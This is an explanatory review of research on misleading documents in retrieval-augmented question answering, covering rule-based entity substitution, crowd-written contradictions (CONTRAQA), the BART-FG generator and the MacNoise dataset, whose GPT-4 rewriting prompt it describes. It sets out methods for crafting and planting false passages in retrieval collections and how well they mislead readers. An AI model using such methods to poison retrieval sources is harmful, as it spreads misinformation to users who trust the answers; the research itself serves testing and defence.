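# Machine-written misleading documents as a test for open-domain question answering, compared with hand-built alterations

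## Question answering with retrieved documents, and what happens when they disagree

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question without being given the passage that contains the answer. Systems usually search a large collection of text, such as Wikipedia, and answer from the documents they find. Researchers call a language model that works this way retrieval-augmented. The documents are sometimes wrong. To measure how much harm this does, researchers take questions with known answers and give the system documents that support a different answer. At first they mostly made these documents by using rules to swap one name for another, or by paying people to edit the text. In 2020 some were already using small language models to alter passages, and researchers have since used larger ones to rewrite whole passages or compose new ones. The effect of a wrong document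 depends on several parts of the system.

### From a question to five passages

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) use a real Google search, "who was the creator of victoria's secret", to illustrate MacNoise, their dataset of passages that language models rewrote to support false answers. In their systems, a retriever picks a handful of passages from the collection, and a second model, called the reader, uses them to answer the question.

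*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the retriever used here. It splits the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. A neural network turns every passage into a list of 768 numbers ahead of time, and a second network does the same to each question when it arrives. The dot product of the two lists is the passage's score, and the highest-scoring passages go to the reader. Training raises the scores of passages that answer a question and lowers the scores of others. The older approach, BM25, matches words, so it has trouble connecting a question about a "bad guy" with a passage about a "villain". On one standard set of questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time with the trained retriever and 59.1% of the time with BM25. Even with unaltered passages, the trained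 retriever failed to place the answer in the top 20 for about a fifth of the questions.

Hong and colleagues kept only the top five passages. For the Victoria's Secret question, the search returns the opening of the company's Wikipedia article, which describes the company as "founded by Roy Raymond, and his wife Gaye Raymond". The dataset counts "Roy Raymond" as correct, so it is the gold answer, and the unaltered passage that supports it is a gold document.

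### Two kinds of reader

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced a reader called Fusion-in-Decoder, or FiD. It has an encoder, which turns text into numerical representations, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The system attaches the question to each passage and encodes every passage separately. The decoder then attends to all the encoded passages at once. With *E* for the encoder, *D* for the decoder, *q* for the question and *p* for the passages, the answer is

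$$a = D\big([E(q,p_1);\ E(q,p_2);\ \ldots;\ E(q,p_n)]\big)$$

The compute needed to encode passages separately grows in proportion to their number, whereas encoding them all together would make it grow with the square. Izacard and Grave could therefore use 100 passages, and going from 10 to 100 raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6 percentage points on the two datasets described below. The design also matters for tests with misleading documents. The order of the passages doesn't affect the answer, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out. The encoder can detect an oddity within a single passage, but it never processes two passages together, so only the decoder can detect a contradiction between them.

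The other kind of reader is a general language model with the passages in its prompt. Hong and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without retraining it for the task. The prompt held one worked example with its own passages, then the five retrieved passages, then the question, along with an instruction to draw on both the passages and the model's own knowledge. The researchers stopped at five passages because the model could take in only 4,097 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they gave FiD the same five to keep the comparison fair. A prompted model receives all the passages together, but their order can matter. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a 2024 survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues, reports work in which large models were markedly sensitive to the order of the evidence.

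### The questions and the scoring

Most of the experiments draw on two collections of questions. One of them, *Natural Questions* by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, started from searches that several people entered into Google within a short time, and kept those for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. About 50 annotators marked the part of the page that answers the question and, where they could, a name, date or other short answer inside it. The open-domain version of the dataset withholds the page and keeps only answers of up to five tokens. Experts who checked the annotations put the precision of the short answers at 84%, so gold answers are usually but not always correct.

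In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then looked for supporting documents. They assumed that a document containing the answer string also answers the question, which held for 75% to 80% of the questions. One of their questions is which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign. A sentence that calls *The Guns of Navarone* a 1961 war film contains the answer but doesn't show that the campaign inspired the film. Altered documents have the same weakness, because researchers generally choose which passages to alter by searching for the answer string.

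The usual score is exact match. A program lowercases the model's answer, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and counts the answer as correct if it equals any answer on the dataset's list. If the list has only "Roy Raymond", then "Roy Raymond." passes but "Roy and Gaye Raymond" fails, although the passage credits both.

Exact match also gives a rough measure of what a model can recall with no documents at all. Researchers call this its parametric knowledge, because it sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. On samples of 256 questions from each dataset, Hong and colleagues obtained these scores with unaltered passages and with none:

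| Reader | Questions | No passages | Five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | Natural Questions | 12.1 | 62.5 |
| FiD | TriviaQA | 4.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 32.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 64.1 | 71.9 |

FiD, a small model trained only on Natural Questions, gets nearly all its information from the passages. GPT-3.5 could answer almost two thirds of the trivia questions without them. A false passage about a trivia question is therefore much more likely to contradict something GPT-3.5 has learned than something FiD has learned.

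### Irrelevant, unhelpful and misleading documents

Much early work on retrieval sorted documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. That leaves out the case that matters most here. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on how confident models should be in their answers, separates three faults:

- An irrelevant document has nothing to do with the question. For the Victoria's Secret question, a passage about the polar bear would do.
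- An unhelpful document shares the topic but lacks the answer, like an account of the company's fashion shows that never mentions a founder.
- A misleading document is on topic and supports a different answer, for example by naming John Thompson as the founder.

Papers use different terms for these faults. Hong and colleagues use "noise" for misleading documents, while NOVA applies it to all three faults. In *RbFT* (2025), which trains models to cope with bad retrieval, a "noisy" document is on topic but unhelpful. Papers also differ on which documents are irrelevant and which are merely unhelpful. In their 2024 slides on the MacNoise paper, Hong and colleagues give a sentence about the Earth revolving around the Sun as an irrelevant document for the question of who proposed the heliocentric theory, but it would be on topic by NOVA's definitions.

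Irrelevant and unhelpful documents can waste a reader's attention and lower its score, but they offer no rival answer. Only a misleading document creates a knowledge conflict, meaning a disagreement between a document and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two documents. (Two accurate documents can also give different answers when the question is ambiguous, say because two people share a name. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, test models on ambiguity, misinformation and noise all at once.)

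Misleading documents are also the hardest of the three kinds to obtain. RbFT drew irrelevant documents at random from the whole collection and took unhelpful ones from search results ranked below 50, but it had to use a language model to create misleading ones by inventing a wrong answer and writing it into the retrieved text.

### Conflict with memory and conflict between documents

Suppose a model learned in training that Roy Raymond founded Victoria's Secret, but the only passage it is given credits John Thompson. Xu and colleagues call this conflict between a document and the model's memory a context-memory conflict. If the model is given both the original passage and the altered one, the documents contradict each other whether or not the model ever learned about the company. This is an inter-context conflict, and the two types often occur together. The survey also describes conflicts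 within a model's memory, which appear when a model gives different answers to rewordings of one question, but these involve no document. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses the same division, and *ReCon* (2026) trains models on document-memory and document-document conflicts together.

What the model should do depends on why the document and its memory disagree. The document is right if the world has changed since training, but the memory is right if someone planted the document to mislead. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), who built the best-known rule-based method for swapping names, wanted models to follow the altered passage, since a system that ignores what it reads cannot keep up with new facts. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, likewise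 hold that a relevant document should always take priority over memory. Hong and colleagues, however, wanted models to give the gold answer despite the altered passages. The answer "John Thompson" would therefore count as a success in one experiment and a failure in another, so scores from the two traditions can't be compared directly.

Longpre and colleagues measured the pull of memory with the memorization ratio. They took only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage, and asked again. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and *p<sub>s</sub>* the share on which it gives the substitute, then

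$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Say a model passes the first round on 200 questions. With altered passages, it gives the original answer on 30, the substitute on 120 and something else on 50. Then *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.15, *p<sub>s</sub>* is 0.60, and the ratio is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2, which means that one in five of the answers that follow either memory or the document follows memory.

The ratio ignores the other 50 answers, so it can hide serious failures. A model that gave 6 original answers, 24 substitutes and 170 others would also score 0.2, although the altered passages had led it to give neither answer to most questions. A low ratio may also mean that the model never knew the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. A model can pass the first round without knowing the answer, since it can read "Roy Raymond" off the page. The ratio isolates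 memory only when the original answer has been removed from every passage that contained it. If one gold document remains, the model may have got the original answer from there.

### Why researchers alter documents on purpose

Real disagreement is common on the web but hard to use as a test. Nobody knows how much there is, because the share of misleading information changes over time and from source to source, as Hong and colleagues note. Someone also has to establish who is right in each dispute. With an altered passage, the gold answer is already known. Researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the alteration, so a drop in the score has only one likely cause.

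Hong and colleagues also varied the share of all retrieved documents that they made misleading, testing perturbation rates of 0%, 15%, 25% and 35%. At the top rate, they altered 453 of the 1,280 passages for their sample from Natural Questions. Only about 48% of the 1,280 passages contained an answer of a kind they could replace, so roughly three quarters of the eligible passages supported something false.

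The drawback of this control is that the alteration may introduce more than a false answer. Longpre and colleagues found that readers relied heavily on memory when a name-swapped passage contradicted it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found very little of this in FiD when the reader had trained on several passages per question, with memorization ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. According to Xu and colleagues, the later paper explains the difference by noting that Longpre and colleagues had used a single passage and that swapping names may have made the text less coherent. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent reliance on memory was a reaction to incoherent text.

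The rule-based version of the Victoria's Secret passage names Patrick Denham as a founder but leaves his wife as Gaye Raymond, and a few lines later a "Raymond" who hasn't been introduced is embarrassed to be buying lingerie. In the MacNoise version, the founders are John Thompson and Gaye Thompson, and the story is consistent. A model could reject Denham because it knows who founded the company or because the surnames don't match, but the Thompson version has no mismatched surnames to give it away. The way researchers make a misleading document may therefore change what the test measures.

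## Misleading documents made by rules and by human editors

Early alterations to reading passages did not contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used rules and crowd workers to add to each paragraph a distracting sentence that only looked like an answer to the question, such as one about a quarterback in a made-up "Champ Bowl". The average score of 16 reading systems fell from 75% to 36%. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues released a program that changes the answer in the passage.

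### Replacing every mention of the answer

Longpre and colleagues start with a question *q*, its answer *a*, and a passage *c* that contains the answer. The program turns them into a new example whose passage supports a different answer:

$$(q,\ a,\ c)\ \rightarrow\ (q,\ a',\ c')$$

It does this in three steps:

1. Find the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. A free software library called spaCy labels the answers and links them to their entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The program discards all other questions.
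2. Choose a replacement, *a′*, by one of four policies.
3. Replace every mention of *a* in the passage with *a′* and leave the other words alone.

The paper illustrates the policies with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage about golden gates in the clouds, guarded by Saint Peter. The last two columns below give the human grading results.

| Policy | Source of the replacement | New guard | Fluent | Correct |
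|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | – |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

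Corpus substitution is the standard method, and most later papers use "entity substitution" to refer to it. Alias substitution creates no conflict, so it works as a control. Type swaps are deliberately absurd, to test whether a model rejects nonsensical text.

The researchers graded 80 to 100 examples per policy themselves. A passage counted as fluent if the new answer was grammatical in context. To measure correctness, the grader read the question and the altered passage and highlighted the words that answered the question. The researchers then compared those words with the substitute answer. Corpus substitution scored 18 points below perfect correctness, but the unaltered passages also fell short, by half as much.

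The grades are more lenient than they appear because the fluency test covers only grammar. A sentence easily passes even if it says that the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven. Hong and colleagues later criticised substitution for creating this kind of mismatch between the new name and the original text.

Mistakes in labelling produce stranger results. The program turned the Jordan River into the "His Airness River", evidently because it had linked "Jordan" to Michael Jordan, the basketball player with that nickname. In another passage, it changed the meaning given for "El Pollo Loco" from "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile".

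### What the swaps showed about T5

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a Google language model that is also the basis of FiD. They trained it to answer from a single retrieved passage. At test time they skipped the search and gave it either the gold document or the altered version.

T5 trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. On up to 20% of questions, it gave the original answer, which no longer appeared in the passage. That figure reached 75% after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

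The memorization ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in training. For the reader trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. Much of the measured memorization was therefore recall of answers from the training set rather than general knowledge T5 had acquired earlier.

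Larger models relied on memory more. The researchers trained versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On the training questions and on new questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose with model size from under 15% to at least 50%, with no sign of levelling off.

*Memory vs. Context?* revisits the effect of size with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. It puts one false statement before the question, for example that the capital of Poland is London, rather than altering a passage. Across six kinds of fact, the correlation between a model's size and its rate of memorized answers was +0.53. This is partly because small models know less. The smaller ones could not name a single book's author even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no memorized answer to give. Size does not determine the rate on its own. The extra training that turns a raw model into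 an assistant lowered the rate of memorized answers by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. Rewording the question could change the rate by tens of points, even with the same model and false statement.

In the T5 experiments, some answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these from the corpus substitutions. Nearly half (47.5%) were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage, such as "the oiled bird" for the altered El Pollo Loco passage. Another 17.5% were unrelated words copied from the passage. Most of the rest were partial or alternative versions of an acceptable answer, which exact match counted as wrong.

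The alias control helps explain these errors. Replacing "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter" changes no facts, yet T5 gave some third answer on at least 15% of such questions. In the sample that the researchers read, 40% of those third answers were variants of the original name that exact match had rejected. Even so, a harmless change of name made the model lose a correct answer on close to one question in ten. Some of the damage from corpus substitution must likewise come from disturbing the text rather than from the conflict.

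Absurd replacements had a different effect, which depended on the type of answer. When the program replaced a date or number with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training set. When the original answer was itself a name, T5 was more likely to accept the substitute. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such models may, by accident, be partly protected against obvious misinformation, although the rest of their paper treats this tendency to keep the original answer as a fault.

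They also tried an extractive reader, which can only copy a span of words from the passage. Its memorization ratio was close to zero because the original answer was no longer there to copy. But it still gave a third answer on at least 15% of the questions, and on 27% of those from NewsQA.

Training on altered passages as well as original ones cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised exact match on unaltered NewsQA passages from 21.4% to 25.8%, so the benefit extended beyond artificial examples.

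### Altering some of a hundred passages

A falsehood usually appears in only some of the passages that a real system retrieves. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi used corpus substitution to study this situation, replacing the answer in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the passages that contained it. The reader, FiD, took 100 passages per question. An average of 16.7 contained the answer for Natural Questions, and 21.5 for TriviaQA.

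The full set of rates is available for 448 of the Natural Questions, which FiD had answered correctly before the change:

| Answer-bearing passages altered | Original answer | Substitute answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 24.7% | 23.5% |
| 75% | 27.9% | 43.0% | 29.1% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 65.3% | 32.3% |

Results on the larger Natural Questions set were nearly the same at the two points that can be compared. With half the passages altered, 52% of answers were the original and 25% were the substitute. With all of them altered, the figures were 2.4% and 64.5%. On TriviaQA, with half the passages altered, original answers outnumbered substitutes by almost four to one.

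The paper concludes that the reader uses memory to break ties, since an even split of passages should otherwise produce roughly equal numbers of original and substitute answers. The results give this some support. With half the passages altered, the memorization ratio was 71% for questions whose answers had appeared in training and 62% for the others. But 62% is still well above half, which could reflect knowledge from T5's earlier training or, equally, how badly some substitutes fit. One passage had the Buffalo Bills winning their division in 1936, before the team existed, and one altered answer to a question about the Detroit Lions' Thanksgiving opponent was "Heartbreak Hotel".

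The researchers also tested more plausible substitutes. On the same 448 questions, they replaced the random substitutes with answers that would be right if the question were read differently. At an even split, the substitute's share rose only from 24.7% to 27.7%. Either the plausibility of the name had little effect on this reader, or the unchanged text around it still favoured the original.

The effect also depended heavily on which passages they altered. Altering a random quarter of them replaced the answer on about 8% of questions. Altering the quarter with the highest retrieval scores, or the quarter to which the reader gave the most attention, replaced it on about 30%. In a further test, they altered everything except the few passages that received the most attention. With one original passage left, FiD gave the original answer 41% of the time and the substitute 33%. With three left,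 it gave the original 69% of the time and the substitute 12%. A few highly ranked false passages can do more harm than many low-ranked ones, so the number of altered documents is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

FiD has a very low memorization ratio, while the ratio for Longpre's T5 is about 27%. Chen, Zhang and Choi attribute most of this gap to how often the passages used in training contained the answer. When a reader trains with only the top passage, the answer is there for about half the questions, and the reader can get the rest right only by memorizing the answers. With 100 passages, the answer is present for almost 89% of questions, so the reader can nearly always copy it.

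Their control supports this explanation. When they gave the reader trained with 100 passages only one altered passage at test time, its ratio was just 1.5%, so a large number of false passages was not what suppressed memory. A reader both trained and tested with one passage had a ratio of 14.1%. That is about half of Longpre's figure, but the two studies used different editions of Natural Questions. Consistent with this explanation, Longpre and colleagues had found that the ratio went up when they trained T5 on lower-ranked passages, which contain the answer less often.

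### What rules do well

Once a substitution program exists, it can alter every suitable passage in a dataset, which Longpre and colleagues name as its main advantage over human annotation. The program also records which string it removed and which it inserted, so every altered passage comes with a label. The label describes the edit exactly but does not always match the passage's meaning, since human graders agreed with the substitute in only 82% of cases. *Faithfulness-QA*, a dataset from 2026, relies on the same scale and automatic labelling to make training data by entity substitution.

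The third advantage is that a small edit can isolate one cause. Chen, Zhang and Choi used rules to change a verb instead of a name, so that "the 1995 Bills won" became "did not win", "might win" or "will win". The passage then supported neither 1995 nor any other year. On questions where the rules had changed every sentence that contained the answer, FiD still gave the original answer 71% of the time after negation, 84% after "might" and 87% after the change to the future tense. Since almost nothing else in the text had changed, FiD probably selects an entity of the right type near the right words and makes little use of the sentence's claim about it. A freely rewritten passage would allow many more explanations.

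Substitution remains useful on recent models for the same reason, although careful rules take work to write. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced all the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones. Each document has its own set of constraints. If a text lists fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and a place name must match the word for its inhabitants. The result is a coherent account of things that don't exist, so it doesn't contradict anything the model has learned.

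Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine did significantly worse on the invented versions when the question required reasoning and the answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points. Yet the models rarely gave the answer from the real article. Because the two versions share a structure, the researchers could conclude that familiarity helps models reason, and that reciting a stored answer is not the main way it helps.

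This took about 200 hours of human work, or two hours per document, even though an AI agent wrote the first draft of the rules and questions. The annotators had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs. Automatic substitution takes little human work largely because it leaves out this checking.

### Paying people to write the falsehoods

Even the most careful substitution only replaces entities. People can mislead in other ways, and Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CONTRAQA*, paid them to do so. The material was about 10,000 paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rewrote each paragraph under four rules:

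- Make at least one more edit than the paragraph has sentences, each in a different place.
- Make at least one long edit that rewrites half a sentence or more.
- Change key information, such as a time, place, purpose or outcome, so that the new version contradicts the original.
- Keep the text fluent and realistic, without offending common sense.

The job was open to workers in five English-speaking countries with an approval rating of at least 90%, and 104 people took part. Each paragraph took about five minutes and paid one dollar, or roughly $12 an hour. The whole collection cost roughly $10,000. Three graduate students in computer science checked the work, and the average acceptance rate was 93.75%.

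Pan and colleagues sorted the changes into six types:

1. **Entity replacement** gives a different person, place, date or number.
2. **Verb replacement** reverses an action. A boycott that may "force" children into dangerous work now "prevents" it.
3. **Adding a restriction** narrows a claim: Nikola Tesla worked every day "but Sunday".
4. **Rephrasing** rewrites a whole sentence. In one case, a study that had warned of harm from boycotts now recommends them.
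5. **Disrupting the order** swaps the properties of two things, for instance by exchanging "former" and "latter".
6. **Consecutive replacement** makes several linked changes, so that a sentence about Eisenhower and the space programme becomes one about MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control project, and the Cuban missile crisis.

Longpre and colleagues' rules can produce only the first type. Several of the other types leave every name unchanged, so a check for odd names would miss them.

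### Masking a phrase and filling the gap

Hiring people to write every falsehood is slow, so Pan and colleagues also built a generator called BART-FG. It uses a rule to choose where to edit a passage and a language model to write the replacement text. This puts it between fixed rules and the later practice of asking a language model for a false passage.

The system first uses a parser to divide each sentence into grammatical units, such as noun phrases and prepositional phrases. It masks one unit at random, and BART, a language model from Facebook, fills the gap with a different phrase. The system repeats this cycle up to three times per sentence, so that later edits can fit earlier ones. If the first edit changes "Santa Clara" to "Atlanta", the second may change "California" to "Georgia".

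The researchers trained BART on Wikipedia text with phrases removed. It had to restore each missing phrase from the rest of the sentence, the neighboring sentences, and the article's opening sentence. This training rewards text that fits its surroundings, which Longpre's program does not use when it picks a replacement. The fit is still only partial. For example, BART-FG moved Super Bowl 50 from Santa Clara to "the Bank of America Stadium in Denver, Colorado", which reads well, but that stadium is in Charlotte, North Carolina.

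### Human and machine fakes in equal numbers

In the first test, which used no search, Pan and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large, an extractive reader, the true paragraph along with one human fake and three from BART-FG. Exact match fell from 87.25 with the true paragraph alone to 61.34. Replacing the fakes with four unrelated paragraphs reduced it only to 80.01, so most of the loss came from the contradictions rather than the extra text. The reader processed each paragraph separately and the system returned the answer with the highest confidence, so it could not detect contradictions between paragraphs.

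They then paired the true paragraph with a single fake from one source at a time. They also trained a classifier to tell real paragraphs from fakes:

| Source of the single fake | Text changed | Reader's exact match | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 19% | 72.02 | 72.86% |
| BART-FG, one edit per sentence | 25% | 81.40 | 78.04% |
| BART-FG, two edits per sentence | 38% | 78.85 | 84.17% |
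| BART-FG, three edits per sentence | 46% | 77.51 | 90.10% |

The human fakes did the most damage with the least change to the text, and they were the hardest for the classifier to detect. More editing made the BART-FG fakes more harmful but also much easier to detect.

The human edits may have been more effective partly because the workers were told to change key information, while BART-FG chose phrases at random. BART-FG would therefore often have left the answer untouched, and a fake that still contains the right answer does not mislead the reader. The exact-match scores thus reflect both how often a fake contradicts the answer and how convincing it is when it does.

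In the 2023 version of the study, the researchers moved to open-domain question answering and added fake passages to the collection that the system searches. They put each type of fake in a separate version of the collection. One contained 2,023 human-written passages. Two contained BART-FG passages, one with 18,233 made by replacing named entities and the other with 19,796 made by replacing grammatical phrases. The fourth contained 10,101 machine-made passages that targeted the answers to particular questions.

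One of the readers was DeBERTaV3, a language model from Microsoft. Its exact match score was 62.30 with the clean collection, 58.16 with the human fakes and 29.52 with the targeted ones. The targeted fakes lowered its score by about 33 points and the human ones by about 4. However, the human collection had only a fifth as many fakes as the targeted one and about a ninth as many as the other machine-made collections, so a search was much less likely to return a human fake. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that machines write more deceptive text.

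Pan and colleagues removed this imbalance by setting one fake of each kind against the others, and the human-written passages showed no advantage. In a similar contest in the 2021 version, with five fakes per paragraph, one of them human-written, the human fake accounted for 31.8% of the reader's wrong answers, compared with an even share of 20%. The change is consistent with the earlier gap coming largely from BART-FG's poor targeting, though the two versions also differ in other ways. By 2023, the practical difference for an attacker or a researcher building a test was mostly price, since each human-written fake cost a dollar and machine-written ones cost very little.

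## How MacNoise has a language model rewrite retrieved passages

By 2023, researchers could easily produce false passages without a purpose-built generator like BART-FG, by giving a general language model a real passage and telling it what to change. Hong and colleagues built MacNoise (short for "machine-generated noise") this way. They had tested models with entity substitution earlier in the same paper, and they wanted a dataset without three faults they saw in that method.

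### Three faults in entity substitution

The most visible fault is what Hong and colleagues call context mismatch, in which names or pronouns clash, as when Patrick Denham has a wife named Gaye Raymond.

Substitution also makes only one kind of false passage, in which another name replaces the answer. It never denies the original answer or offers several answers at once. Occasionally, the replacement will be another name for the right answer. If the program changed "Samuel Clemens" to "Mark Twain" in a sentence about the author of *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, the sentence would still be true, but the dataset would label it false.

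Hong and colleagues present all three faults as intuitions and measure only context mismatch. Accidental aliases must be rare, as they acknowledge, because the program would have to pick another name for the same person out of thousands. The complaint about a single kind of noise applies to Longpre's program more than to rules in general, since Chen, Zhang and Choi had already used rules to negate sentences.

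Their main worry was that a model trained to recognise altered passages using examples made by substitution may learn to look for mismatched names, which would not help it detect a carefully written falsehood.

### Which passages qualify

MacNoise starts with the Wikipedia passages that the trained retriever finds for Natural Questions and TriviaQA. As with entity substitution, a passage qualifies if it contains the gold answer and that answer is a name, date or number. Both methods therefore alter the same passages, so each language-model rewrite can easily be compared with the rule-based alteration of the same original.

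It also means that MacNoise inherits an unnecessary restriction to questions whose answers are named entities. A substitution program needs the type of name to insert, but a language model can rewrite a passage whatever the answer is. The excluded questions make up 35% of the Natural Questions development set (3,099 of 8,757) and 51% of the TriviaQA one (4,542 of 8,837).

Each evaluation set has 1,280 passages, of which about 615 qualify in Natural Questions and about 865 in TriviaQA. At the highest perturbation rate, 453 passages in each set are false. That leaves about 160 intact gold documents for Natural Questions and more than 400 for TriviaQA, so the same nominal rate is a much harsher test on Natural Questions.

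### The prompt

Hong and colleagues publish the whole prompt. It begins "You are a novel writing AI" and gives the model the job of making up a story. The model then receives the question, one retrieved passage and the list of gold answers, and has to rewrite the passage so that it gives a different answer. Three rules apply:

1. The rewritten passage must still answer the question, and any names or phrases that appear in the question must stay the same.
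2. The rewritten passage should be about as long as the original.
3. The original answer should not appear. If the model cannot remove it, the new text should deny that answer or stop supporting it.

The length rule exists because GPT models tend to be wordy. Hong and colleagues add in their slides that a difference in length would let a model identify the altered passages without using their content.

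The prompt lists three suggested strategies after the rules: rewrite the passage so that it no longer supports the answer, replace the entity, or negate the sentence that contains the answer. It ends by requiring "a completely different style" and correct punctuation.

Some of these instructions conflict. Suppose the model follows the advice to negate and writes that Roy Raymond did not found Victoria's Secret. The passage would then mislead readers about Raymond and no longer support the gold answer, but it would break the first rule because it doesn't name another founder.

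The model also chooses the false answer and returns only the rewritten passage, so a researcher who wants that answer has to extract it from the text, whereas a substitution program records the name it inserted. Some experiments need the false answer, such as those in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), which adjusts the internal activity of language models to make them follow the document they are given. The paper uses MacNoise as paired passages, each with its own correct answer, and counts a success when a model switches from the original answer to the one in the rewritten passage.

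The prompt contains only one passage, so the model may choose different false answers when it rewrites two passages about the same question. One rewrite might credit John Thompson and the next somebody else. A reader would then face false passages that contradict one another as well as the truth, and these are probably easier to resist than false passages that agree. An attacker who wanted to plant one particular falsehood would write a different prompt.

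### Two models and a change in their behaviour

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages and GPT-4 wrote the evaluation passages, because Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether a system trained on the weaker model's falsehoods could handle a stronger model's. Cost must have mattered too. GPT-4's output cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-3.5-turbo's, so each passage it rewrote cost roughly one cent, not counting the prompt. Each human-written fake in the study by Pan and colleagues cost a dollar. Even with the cheaper model, the researchers limited the training data to the top 20 passages per question.

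The Natural Questions version of MacNoise came first. By the time work began on the TriviaQA version, OpenAI's models had changed, and the prompt that had worked before no longer produced passages of consistent quality. Adding three good examples from the finished Natural Questions set to the prompt fixed this.

Running the published prompt again will not reproduce the MacNoise passages. The paper identifies the model only as "GPT-4", without a dated version, and the company can replace the model behind that name. Hong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to zero, but this does not prevent the output from changing when the model is replaced.

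The two halves of MacNoise were also made using different procedures. If a reader does better on the TriviaQA half, the reason may be the questions, the larger number of intact gold documents, the three examples in the prompt or the change of model. The examples may also have steered GPT-4 towards the kinds of rewriting they showed, so a description of the Natural Questions passages may not fit the TriviaQA ones.

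The rewritten passages are still available. Hong, Kim and colleagues list the training set and both evaluation sets in their code repository, *Discern-and-Answer*, along with substituted versions of the Natural Questions data. The evaluation files specify which passages are made false at each perturbation rate, so other researchers can repeat the tests exactly, even though they cannot regenerate the same passages. With entity substitution, they can repeat both the tests and the alterations, because the program is public and runs the same way every time.

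### Four noise types

Nobody asked the models for particular types of rewriting. Every passage came from the same general instructions, and Hong and colleagues sorted a sample of GPT-4's output by hand afterwards. They found four noise types and published one example of each beside its rule-made twin:

| Noise type | Question | Gold answer | Rule-made answer | MacNoise answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
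| Global revision | When did the Buffalo Bills last win their division? | 1995 | between 1652 and 1674 | 2020 |
| Local revision | Who created Victoria's Secret? | Roy Raymond | Patrick Denham | John Thompson |
| Additional context | Who plays Tobias on *NCIS*? | Joseph Peter Spano | Jaeden Lieberher | Michael Thomas Grant |
| Entity replacement with context match | What is the southernmost part of Canada? | Middle Island | Mid Glamorgan | South Point Island |

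**Global revision** rewrites most of the passage. In one example, the original describes the Buffalo Bills' 1995 American football season, which ended in a playoff loss to the Pittsburgh Steelers. The substitution program replaced each "1995" with a date range from another question, which produced "the between 1652 and 1674 Bills". GPT-4 instead wrote an account of the 2020 season, with a different coach, record and set of playoff opponents.

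The rewrite is fluent, but the original answer, 1995, appears three times in a passage that was supposed to omit it. It is in the passage title, which is still "1995 Buffalo Bills season", and it appears twice more as the year of the team's previous successes. The text does not support 1995 as the year of the team's latest title, so the rewrite satisfies the fallback in the third rule. But a program that identifies gold documents by searching for the answer string would count this one as gold.

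**Local revision** replaces the answer and edits the nearby text to fit. In the Victoria's Secret passage, GPT-4 changed the founders to the Thompsons but kept most of the facts, including the year, the city and the "ugly, floral-print nylon nightgowns". It also reordered the sentences, dropped a reference to *Newsweek* and added a sentence about the Thompsons seeing a need for a more welcoming shop. The passage grew from about 100 words to nearly 140.

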